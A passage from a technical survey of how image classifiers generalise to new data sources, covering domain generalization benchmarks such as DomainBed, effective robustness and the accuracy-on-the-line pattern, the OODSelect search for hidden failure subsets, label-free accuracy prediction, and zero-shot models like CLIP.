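The usual measure of error depends on the classifier's confidence as well as its answers. The best weight for a cue that is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), as in Alavi's model of ordinary training. The best weight for the background is 2.9 at home and 2.2 in source B, so no single classifier that uses the background is best for both. The best weight for shape is 1.4 in both, so a classifier that uses only shape meets the condition.

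*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that solving this problem exactly is generally infeasible. In practice, IRM multiplies the network's output by a number fixed at 1 and measures how steeply each source's error would change if that number changed. A steep slope means that the classifier isn't optimal for that source, so training penalises the square of the slope. The developer has to choose the penalty's weight. The main theoretical guarantee covers only linear models, and only if the training sources differ enough.

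CORAL, short for correlation alignment, makes the features themselves look alike across sources. For each pair of training sources, it compares the mean of every feature and the covariances, which measure how the features vary together. It adds the differences to the usual error:

average error + λ × sum over pairs of sources of (squared difference in means + squared difference in covariances)

A feature that responds to the thick black outlines of cartoons has a much higher mean for cartoons than for photos, so CORAL discourages it. But alignment can also discourage a good feature if a class is more common in some sources than in others. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, a feature that detected pneumonia perfectly would have a much higher mean at Mount Sinai than at NIH, where pneumonia was rarer, and CORAL would penalise it.

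### Fourteen methods with the same tuning budget

Earlier papers had tested their methods with different networks and different amounts of tuning, so a better score did not necessarily mean a better method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested all 14 methods, including ERM, under the same conditions. Except on the digit datasets, every method started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and used the same random crops and colour changes. For each method and test source, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the size of the training steps. They ran the study three times, training 58,000 networks in all.

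The table gives average accuracy on the held-out sources for three of the methods.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5% | 52.0% | 51.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.5% | 78.8% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.5% | 86.2% |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 64.3% | 68.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
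| Average | 66.6% | 65.4% | 67.5% |

CORAL had the highest average, 0.9 points above ERM. Group DRO, which treated each source as a group, averaged 64.8%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM by more than one point and none of the improvements was statistically significant.

The average over all seven datasets understates the differences between the methods, because nearly all of them scored the same on the two digit datasets. On the other five, CORAL averaged 64.6% and ERM 63.3%, and on Office-Home alone CORAL led by 2.2 points. Many of the methods can also behave like ERM, since tuning can reduce the weight of their extra term to zero, and this makes a tie with ERM more likely.

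A bigger network helped more than any of the methods. On the same five datasets, replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's average from 58.0% to 63.3%. ERM beat many previously published results partly because some of them came from the smaller network.

### Choosing a model without the test source

Someone has to choose among the 20 networks that each search produces. With a random split, the developer would pick the one with the best score on validation images from the test source, but in domain generalisation no such images are available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing:

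- set aside some images from each training source and take the network that is most accurate on them;
- hold out each training source in turn, take the settings that do best on average on the held-out sources, and retrain with those settings on all the training sources; or
- take the network that is most accurate on labelled images from the test source.

They call the third selection method an oracle and say it is not a valid way to run a benchmark. They included it to find out how much better model selection could be.

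| How the network was chosen | ERM, average | CORAL, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training sources | 66.6% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Each training source held out in turn | 63.2% | 65.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Images from the test source | 68.7% | 69.2% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

In the second row, CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points, which exceeds the one-point limit. How the model was selected also affected ERM's average more than switching to CORAL did. On Terra Incognita, selecting with images from the test source raised ERM's accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0%.

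Colored MNIST shows why tuning on the test source reveals which cue to use there. In Arjovsky and colleagues' design, a digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in every source. Its colour indicates the right label 90% of the time in one source, 80% in another and 10% in the third. If the training sources are the same size, we can use these figures to work out which cue ERM should follow for each choice of test source.

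| Held-out source | Colour right in the training images | Cue that ERM should follow | Expected test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour right 90% of the time | 45% | Shape | 75% |
| Colour right 80% of the time | 50% | Shape | 75% |
| Colour right 10% of the time | 85% | Colour | 10% |

The expected average is 53%, close to the 51.5% that ERM scored. A network that always followed shape would average 75%.

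In the last rotation, a network that follows colour is right on 85% of the validation images from the training sources, while one that follows shape is right on 75%. Choosing the network with the highest validation score therefore selects one that follows colour, even if one of the 20 networks follows shape. On images from the test source, the same two networks score 10% and 75%, so choosing by that score selects the one that follows shape. However, the developer has then used labels from the supposedly unseen source to learn that colour is misleading there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used separate images for tuning and scoring, so IRM's rise from 52.0% to 67.7% comes from information about the source, not from tuning on the images used for scoring.

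Holding out a training source for validation doesn't allow a fair test of IRM on Colored MNIST, because the dataset has only three sources. With one held out for testing and another for validation, each trial network learns from a single source, so IRM has no second source to compare it with.

The test source can also influence results less directly, for instance when researchers limit their search to training settings that did well on it before. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, recommend testing each trained network on several unseen sources, because settings that suit one source by chance are less likely to suit them all. In their experiment on three sources from NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by background or surroundings, tuning on the test data raised accuracy by 1.3 points when settings were chosen separately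 for each source, and by 0.7 points when all three shared the same settings.

### What pretraining has already covered

Almost every network in these comparisons was pretrained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. When photographs are the held-out source, these networks have therefore already seen photographs in pretraining, though not in fine-tuning.

Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a ResNet-50 in two ways. In one, they refitted only the last layer on the training sources, so all the features came from ImageNet. In the other, they trained the whole network further.

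| Held-out source | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photos | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, photographs | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| Office-Home, art | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| Office-Home, clip art | 50.3% | 51.1% |

On PACS photos, features learned from paintings, cartoons and sketches added nothing to those from ImageNet. On most of Office-Home, further training of the whole network made it worse. Scores on these sources mainly measure how well a method preserves what the network learned from ImageNet, rather than how well it finds cues that hold across the training sources. PACS sketches are an exception, since training the whole network added 31 points there.

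Yu and colleagues recommend starting from networks pretrained on images without labels. On Office-Home, retraining all of such a network gave 57.3% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for retraining only its last layer, which they take as a sign that less information had leaked. But this network was probably trained on photographs too. Its features may instead have been less suited to classifying objects, which would also lower accuracy when only the last layer is retrained.

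The problem is probably larger for networks pretrained on images from across the web, which include many drawings and paintings. Researchers have tested for it by training some of these networks on collections with the drawings removed.

### Newer networks and comparisons

Stronger pretrained networks have raised scores more than new training methods did in the original comparison. With ordinary training (ERM) on Office-Home, Yu and colleagues got 58.5% accuracy from a ResNet-18, 65.5% from a ResNet-50 and 73.5% from a vision transformer. CORAL beat ERM by 2.2 points on the same dataset.

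Another improvement, weight averaging, works with ordinary training and doesn't use the differences between sources. A network's weights keep changing even late in training, so the weights at any single stopping point are partly accidental. Averaging them over many steps makes the final network depend less on when training stopped. In 2021, Cha and colleagues reported that a version of this method raised accuracy on DomainBed's datasets by more than CORAL had.

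In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) evaluated 26 methods, including IRM and group DRO, on other datasets, using more than 100,000 trained models. They created shifts by controlling which combinations of properties appeared in training. In a set of drawn shapes, for instance, every training square might be red and every ellipse yellow, some background colours might be missing, or both. All combinations were equally common in the test images.

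Two shifts together usually lowered accuracy more than one, but adding an easier shift to a hard one often lowered it no further. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others. Data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the pictures) gave the best results overall, ahead of methods designed for distribution shift.

Augmentation can counter shortcuts directly. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features, since a network trained on randomly recoloured pictures cannot rely much on colour. Augmentation therefore helps most when it happens to alter the misleading cue. Jeon and colleagues varied colour and size, among other cues, in their drawn shapes. Common augmentations change both, which may have favoured augmentation methods on the shapes, but these methods also did best on the study's real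 photographs. In DomainBed, the standard augmentations raised ERM's accuracy by almost 5 points on Terra Incognita but lowered it by about 1 on Office-Home.

In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) added information from a language model to the training of image classifiers. On Waterbirds, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 20.2%, so the classifiers still got about four in five of these pictures wrong. The study did not hold out sources as DomainBed does, so its methods cannot be ranked against CORAL or IRM.

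### Why ordinary training did so well

The comparison ranks methods against each other and does not measure how much any of them relies on a shortcut, so ERM's strong showing is not evidence that shortcuts are rare. Methods that all follow the same misleading cue will tie, as roughly happened on Colored MNIST, where all 14 methods scored between 51.4% and 56.2% when the researchers chose networks using the training sources. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports subsets, amounting to 6% of the PACS test pictures and 30% of those from VLCS, on which networks with better in-distribution accuracy did worse.

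The methods themselves failed on Colored MNIST, the one dataset in the suite with a known shortcut of this kind. According to *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022), most of them learned features that were invariant across the training sources but not on the test source. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from different hospitals, enforcing invariance made the features worse for new hospitals. IRM's score of 67.7% on Colored MNIST with the oracle shows that it can suppress the colour cue to some extent with the right settings. Part of the failure there therefore comes from choosing a network by its accuracy on sources where the shortcut works.

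The other datasets are weak tests of whether a method removes shortcuts. The sources in PACS differ mainly in which features they contain (diversity shift). Photos, paintings and cartoons nearly all have colour, so comparing them might never show that colour is unreliable, and a network trained on them could still depend on it when tested on black-and-white sketches. IRM relies on cues whose link with the label changes between the training sources, and there are few of these in such a case. Terra Incognita is a more promising test, since each camera has its own background and mix of species. IRM and CORAL both scored 1.5 points above ERM there, but the standard error of ERM's score was 1.8 points.

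ERM's success suggests that the specialised methods of the time had little practical advantage, at least for developers who could not tune on the new source. It is poor evidence that ordinary training avoids shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise such developers to use ERM or CORAL. They also doubt that some of the tasks are realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a small set of them. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test.

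## Hundreds of models compared: does accuracy at home predict accuracy elsewhere?

The DomainBed study compared 14 ways of training a network. In 2020, Taori and colleagues instead tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with ordinary training on ImageNet, 86 whose developers had tried to make them more robust, and 30 trained on far more data. Some conditions used unedited pictures from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Most of the others used ImageNet's own pictures, altered with effects such as noise, blur or artificial snow.

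### Accuracy above the trend

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on ImageNet to 75% on a new test set, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the new test set, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 1. Taori and colleagues use this pair to show that accuracy on the new source is a poor measure of robustness, because it also depends on how accurate the model is in general.

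The size of the drop can also be misleading, because it usually depends on the model's accuracy on the original test set. On ImageNetV2, for instance, more accurate models tend to lose fewer points, even if none of them is unusually robust.

Taori and colleagues instead compare each model with the trend for ordinary models. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the home test and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one, and let β(x) be the new accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with home accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

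ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

EfficientNet-L2, one of the best models in the study, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The trend predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so ρ is 80.8 − 79.7, or 1.1 points. This is about an eighth of the predicted drop.

A training method can raise ρ and still be useless, if it lowers accuracy on the new source and lowers accuracy at home even more. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a modified model f′ with the original f on the new source:

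τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes, shows why both ρ and τ are needed. One of the tests gives a model up to 20 nearly identical neighbours of a video frame and counts its answer as wrong if it fails on any of them. On this test, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average ρ of 4.3 points, meaning they lost less accuracy than the trend predicted. But their average τ was −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on the difficult frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

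### Few methods beat the trend

The trend accounted for nearly all the variation in accuracy between ordinary models on ImageNetV2 and for 95% of it on ObjectNet. Most attempts to make models more robust left them close to the trend. The table gives some results for ImageNetV2.

| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | ρ, in points |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2, with 300 million Google pictures | 88.32% | 1.11 |
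| ResNet-101, with the same 300 million pictures | 79.20% | −0.23 |
| ResNeXt-101, with a billion Instagram pictures | 82.69% | 1.59 |
| Wide ResNet-101, with a larger ImageNet collection | 84.78% | −1.35 |
| ResNet-50, with synthetically altered pictures (DeepAugment) | 76.66% | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50, with repainted pictures, then ordinary ones | 76.72% | −0.04 |

These values are small compared with the uncertainty. With 10,000 test pictures, sampling error can move a model's score by about 0.8 points either way, although part of that error is shared by all models tested on the same pictures.

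Resistance to artificial damage, such as noise and blur, predicted ρ poorly on new photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet, but 0.61 and 0.52 for two sets of video frames.

Some methods did much better on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, cartoons and sculptures. One adversarially trained network had a ρ of 22.7 points there and a τ of 5.7, so it passed both tests. Combining DeepAugment with another method of altering the training pictures gave a ρ of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. For a large network trained with the same combination, ρ on ImageNetV2 was only 0.25, so a method can help with one kind of new source and do almost nothing for another.

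Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were small and irregular. The two networks trained on the same 300 million Google pictures fell on opposite sides of the trend. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the data matters more than the amount. When they trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, or on subsets with fewer classes, accuracy changed but ρ did not. This is good evidence that more pictures of the same kind don't raise ρ, at least up to ImageNet's size. The evidence for diversity is weaker, because no experiment varied diversity while keeping the number of pictures fixed.

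### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same relationship on other datasets in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, each on images from one source, and plotted each model's accuracy on new images from that source against its accuracy on images from a different source. On many datasets the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern now called accuracy on the line.

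The lines are straighter on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change. In the model of image difficulty that Recht and colleagues proposed, making all the images harder by the same amount lowers every classifier's probit value equally. The table shows how a fall of 0.5 in probit value would change accuracy.

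| Home accuracy | Probit value at home | Probit value on the new source | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 0 | −0.5 | 30.9% | 19.1 |
| 84.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| 97.7% | 2 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 4.4 |

The raw drops differ by a factor of four, but the three models lie on one straight line in probit values.

Miller and colleagues measured how well a line fits by R², the share of the variation in new-source accuracy that it accounts for.

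| Training source and new source | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, and a later repetition of its collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, and the same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images, and images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

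On CIFAR-10, simple methods that predate neural networks, such as labelling a picture by its nearest neighbours, fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a network's size, its training time or the number of training pictures moved it along the line but not off it. This was surprising because existing theory limits how far the two accuracies can differ but doesn't predict a particular relation between them.

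The linear relationship has exceptions. Miller and colleagues list iWildCam among the successes, but for networks trained from scratch, the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. The relationship was also weaker for some artificial changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, such as random noise. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from different hospitals, models with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the test hospital. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. Randomly altering the training pictures reduced the spread, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relationship.

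A close fit to the line helps a developer choose between models, because the model that is more accurate at home will probably be more accurate elsewhere. But fitting the line requires labelled images from the new source, and even with a perfect fit, every model could be much less accurate there.

### Shortcuts under a rising line

According to Salaudeen and colleagues, researchers have often taken these lines as evidence that harmful shortcuts are uncommon. These researchers reason that if models improved at home by relying on cues that fail elsewhere, accuracy on the new source should fall as home accuracy rises.

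The cow and camel example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose each network classifies a randomly chosen share w of images by the background and the rest by the animal's shape. Accuracy is 80 + 15w percent at home and 80 − 30w percent on source A, where the background is useless. If the networks differ only in w, each point gained at home comes with a loss of 2 points on source A, so the line slopes downwards.

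But on source B, where the background is right 90% of the time, accuracy is 80 + 10w percent, so the line slopes upwards even though the networks that score best rely most on the shortcut. The line can also rise on source A if the networks differ more in how well they recognise shapes than in how much they use the background. If all the networks used the background equally, this would cause none of the differences between them but could still cause much of their loss of accuracy.

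Salaudeen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Teney and colleagues that used a more diverse selection of models and found that some real datasets did not show the strong positive relation. On some of these, the line sloped downward, so models with higher accuracy at home tended to have lower accuracy elsewhere.

The line can also rise even if the better models do worse on one group of images. In this made-up example, 300 of the 1,000 images from a new source have misleading backgrounds.

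| | Home test | 700 ordinary images | 300 misleading images | All 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 85% | 80% | 60% | 74.0% |
| Model Y | 92% | 92% | 45% | 77.9% |

Model Y is better at home and on the new source as a whole, but 15 points worse on the misleading images.

### Searching for the hidden images

Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to search for such groups when nobody has labelled the misleading cue. It works as follows:

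1. Train many models on the home source, varying their design, pretraining and settings. For the image datasets, the team trained between 944 and 4,200 models.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on home test images and convert it to the probit scale.
3. Record which images from the new source each model classifies correctly.
4. Choose a fixed number of those images, S, so that the correlation between home accuracy and accuracy on the chosen images is as low as possible.
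5. Check the correlation on models that played no part in choosing the images.

There are far too many possible subsets to try each one. The method therefore gives every image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to

minimise correlation(home accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ × (S − sum of all s_j)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly. The researchers used 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to tune the procedure and the remaining 20% for the final result.

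The correlation is 1 if accuracy on the chosen images rises in a straight line with home accuracy, and −1 if it falls in a straight line. Salaudeen and colleagues count values below −0.3 as an inverse relation. For each source, the table shows the largest set of images they list with a correlation of about −0.3. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models influence it less.

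| New source | Images | Correlation, all images | Images chosen | Correlation, chosen images | Rank correlation, chosen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from MIMIC | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Terra Incognita, one camera | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS, photographs from LabelMe | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |
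| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |

Smaller sets gave stronger negative correlations: −0.77 on 1,000 Terra Incognita pictures and −0.99 on 10,000 chest X-rays. For the 55,000 chest X-rays, the paper also charts a correlation of −0.60, compared with 0.86 for all the images. The difference between −0.60 and −0.46 is about one standard error.

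In the chest X-ray task, models had to tell whether an image showed any abnormality. They had trained on four collections other than MIMIC, which comes from a single institution. This is the strongest case because the two kinds of correlation agree for nearly every number of images.

Some rows in the table look different when rank correlations are used, although Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions do not change. For the 250 sketches and for hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a minority of models with unusual scores probably makes the ordinary correlation negative. For the 1,000 Terra Incognita pictures, the rank correlation is only −0.22. Both correlations are negative for a smaller set of 15,000 images from hospital 5, at −0.58 and −0.71.

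### Did the selection create the result?

The researchers picked the images to make the correlation negative, so a negative correlation on the models used for picking would mean very little. With thousands of images, a search can always find some that weaker models happened to get right, but such accidents should disappear on new models. The correlations in the table come from models held out of the search. For the chest X-rays, there were about 360 of these models, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for that result.

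Held-out models can still resemble the models used to choose the images. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, for example, have much the same design. In a stricter test, the team split the models by family, so that all ResNets, for instance, were used either to choose images or in the final test, but not both. This changed the strength of the correlation, but it remained negative for chest X-rays.

The team also tested whether any subset of images would produce the same effect. Random sets of 55,000 chest X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the full collection. When the team picked the images least like the training images, as measured by CLIP features, the correlations were often positive. How unfamiliar an image looks therefore does not explain the effect.

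The comparison with the images that models most often misclassified is harder to interpret. Salaudeen and colleagues describe its correlations as near zero and conclude that OODSelect does more than find difficult images. The correlation was 0.00 for the 1,000 hardest chest X-rays, but an image that every model misclassifies cannot separate good models from bad ones, whatever the reason for the failures. For the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays the correlation was −0.44, and for the 500 hardest images from hospital 5 it was −0.51. The 7,500 chest X-rays that OODSelect chose had a stronger correlation of −0.98, but difficult images and chosen images seem to have something in common.

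All these checks test new models on the same images. OODSelect needs the correct labels and every model's predictions to choose images, so it gives no rule for recognising similar images at another hospital. ImageNet-A has a related weakness, since its images were also selected using models' mistakes.

### Shortcuts or wrong labels

A shortcut would make better models do worse on a consistent group of images, but wrong labels could do the same. If an X-ray with a clear abnormality is labelled "no finding", a model that recognises the abnormality counts as wrong, so better models will count as wrong more often.

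Wrong labels can have this effect even if they are fairly uncommon, because a correlation does not depend on how large the differences in accuracy are. Suppose every model is right on 50,000 of the 55,000 chosen X-rays, and the other 5,000 have wrong labels. A model that recognises the true state of 70% of those 5,000 is marked correct on only the other 30%, while one that recognises 80% is marked correct on 20%. Over all 55,000 images, their accuracies are 93.6% and 92.7%. With many such models, the correlation would be close to −1, although the better model scores less than a point lower and only 7% of the MIMIC images have wrong labels.

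The same calculation applies if the 5,000 images have a misleading cue instead of a wrong label. Many of the images chosen by the search may make no difference to the ranking of the models, since the search can include such images as long as it leaves out enough of those on which better models do better. So the 77% figure does not mean that shortcuts cause mistakes on 77% of the X-rays.

Salaudeen and colleagues dismiss label errors based on the most-misclassified images, but they mention only uniform errors, which affect all images equally. The five X-ray collections also had different annotation guidelines, so a model that had learned the training hospitals' rules more exactly would disagree with MIMIC's labels more often wherever the rules differ. This would be concept shift and would not involve a shortcut. Radiologists could test both explanations by relabelling a sample of the chosen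 X-rays and a sample of the rest.

The team looked for a cue that the chosen images had in common. Among the chosen chest X-rays, 68% had a label for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of the full collection. The chosen X-rays also differed from the full collection in the proportions of patients by sex and race and in how often devices such as tubes appeared. These differences are only clues, because researchers in the earlier X-ray studies edited images or varied how well a cue predicted the label, and this team did neither.

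For the photographs, the team used language and image models to describe what set the chosen pictures apart. The descriptions for Terra Incognita included frost, motion blur and glare, which could simply make an animal harder to see. One description for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", although VLCS is a set of everyday photographs. Salaudeen and colleagues call this approach inconsistent.

Their results undermine the argument that a rising line makes harmful shortcuts unlikely. At least for chest X-rays, the correlation can be 0.86 even when the models that are best at home tend to do worse on a large group of images. The cause of those mistakes is still unknown.

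### Predicting accuracy without labels

Measuring ρ, fitting a line and running OODSelect all require labelled images from the new source. A hospital that wants to use an existing model may have thousands of its own X-rays but no labels for them. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled images.

One of the simplest methods uses the model's confidence to predict its accuracy on new images. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled home images. The developer finds the confidence level that exactly 900 of those images exceed, then counts how many new images exceed it. If 750 out of 1,000 do, the predicted accuracy is 75%. Another method compares the answers of several models, assuming that agreement between them falls along with accuracy.

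Shortcuts can make both methods fail. A network that recognizes cows by the grass around them may label a camel on grass as a cow with high confidence, and a second network with the same shortcut will give the same label.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting a model's performance, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, including most of the image datasets from the earlier sections. It measured how closely each method's predicted ranking of the models matched their actual ranking. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had tested the methods mainly on corruptions, so they had looked more reliable than they were.

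A recent proposal doesn't use any images from the new source. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, score a model by how consistently it treats images that ought to get similar answers. For chest X-rays, they take pairs of images of the same patient from successive visits, and random pairs from different patients. The score is

STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference in output within same-patient pairs / average squared difference within random pairs)

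If the averages are 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 0.8. For photographs, the pairs come from the same ImageNet class or from different classes.

The team tested 44 chest X-ray models on collections from other institutions. The rank correlation between the score and the models' average AUC was between 0.84 and 0.86 on three collections. It was 0.31 on a fourth, which tests for pneumonia alone, and rose to 0.66 when the score used only the models' pneumonia output. For 27 ImageNet models, the rank correlation was 0.98 on ObjectNet and at least 0.90 on four other test sets.

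On chest X-rays, a model's ordinary AUC on home images predicts its AUC elsewhere about as well as the score does. On the probit scale, the correlation with AUC elsewhere was between 0.79 and 0.83 for home AUC on the three collections, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the score. The score does add some information beyond home performance. It had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.51 with how far each model lay above or below the line, and on the ImageNet tests it remained informative after the researchers had allowed for home accuracy.

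A consistent model can still be using a shortcut. A network whose answer depends only on the patient's sex would treat both X-rays in every same-patient pair identically and get a perfect score of 1 without detecting any disease. The method penalises reliance on cues that change between a patient's visits, such as the position of a marker, but rewards reliance on those that stay the same.

*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) aims to predict a loss of accuracy before it appears. Small networks learned to sort handwritten digits into two groups, using images in which a coloured pixel in the corner always indicated the correct group. A simple classifier used quantities measured during training, such as the network's confidence, to predict whether accuracy on digits without the pixel was about to fall behind. It was right 74% of the time,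 compared with 50% for guessing, but only 58% of the time on a network with a different design.

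## CLIP and other models trained on web images

Taori and colleagues found that training on more data gave ImageNet models only small and irregular gains on new sources. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lost far less accuracy on the same kinds of test. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures with text from the web, without using ImageNet's labels. Researchers have since disagreed about whether such models handle new sources better or were just trained on pictures from more of them.

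### Matching pictures to text

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. In the training task that OpenAI's *CLIP* describes, the model gets a picture and 32,768 randomly chosen texts and has to predict which text came with the picture. Writing s_ij for the similarity between the numbers for picture i and text j, the model's probability for text j is

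P(text j, given picture i) = e^(s_ij / τ) / sum over all texts k of e^(s_ik / τ)

The number τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Training raises the probability of the right text for each picture and of the right picture for each text.

The same formula allows zero-shot classification, which assigns pictures to named classes without labelled examples from that task. To separate dogs from cats, a developer compares each picture with the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". If the similarities are 0.28 and 0.25 and τ is 0.01, the formula gives the first text a probability of 95%.

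Training on web images and their accompanying text does not separate an object from its surroundings. If the texts that accompany cow pictures often mention fields, grass helps the model match pictures to texts, and training rewards the model for using it. Although a zero-shot model can't learn a shortcut from ImageNet's training pictures, it can learn one from the web and keep using it wherever the same cue predicts the label.

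### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

CLIP's developers compared its best version with ResNet-101, an ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ImageNet. The other rows give both models' accuracy on the five sets of new pictures described earlier.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
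| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The 74.4-point lead on ImageNet-A is the hardest to interpret, because that set contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, and ResNet-101 is a deeper network of the same design. ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch are better evidence because they were not filtered this way.

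OpenAI suggests that ordinary models "cheat" by optimising only for the benchmark. To test this, the developers fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features on ImageNet's training images. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNetV2, but fell on the other four test sets, by between 1.9 points on ImageNet-A and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

Most of what the classifier learned was therefore useful only on pictures collected the way ImageNet's were. Some of it may have been shortcuts, but the classifier could also have learned ImageNet's labelling habits, such as whether to call a photograph of a desk with a screen "desk" or "screen" when both are correct. ImageNetV2 copied the labelling procedure, so this knowledge would carry over to it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and the developers say they have no confident answer.

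They also fitted classifiers to fewer ImageNet examples. With 16 examples per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but had lower average accuracy on the new sources. The features were the same in both cases, so the drop in accuracy came from how the classifier used them.

### Scores of models from 2025

Several companies have since trained similar models on billions of web pictures. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced a family of Meta models and compared it with others, including Google's SigLIP 2. They took some of SigLIP 2's scores from its developers' paper and measured the rest themselves. All the scores below are zero-shot.

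| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, best version (2021) | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% | 88.9% | 60.2% | 77.1% |
| SigLIP 2, small | 78.2% | 71.4% | 73.6% | 91.7% | 68.9% | 55.0% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 78.4% | 71.7% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 66.1% | 62.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 96.6% | 77.4% | 90.5% |
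| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 96.5% | 76.5% | 92.6% |

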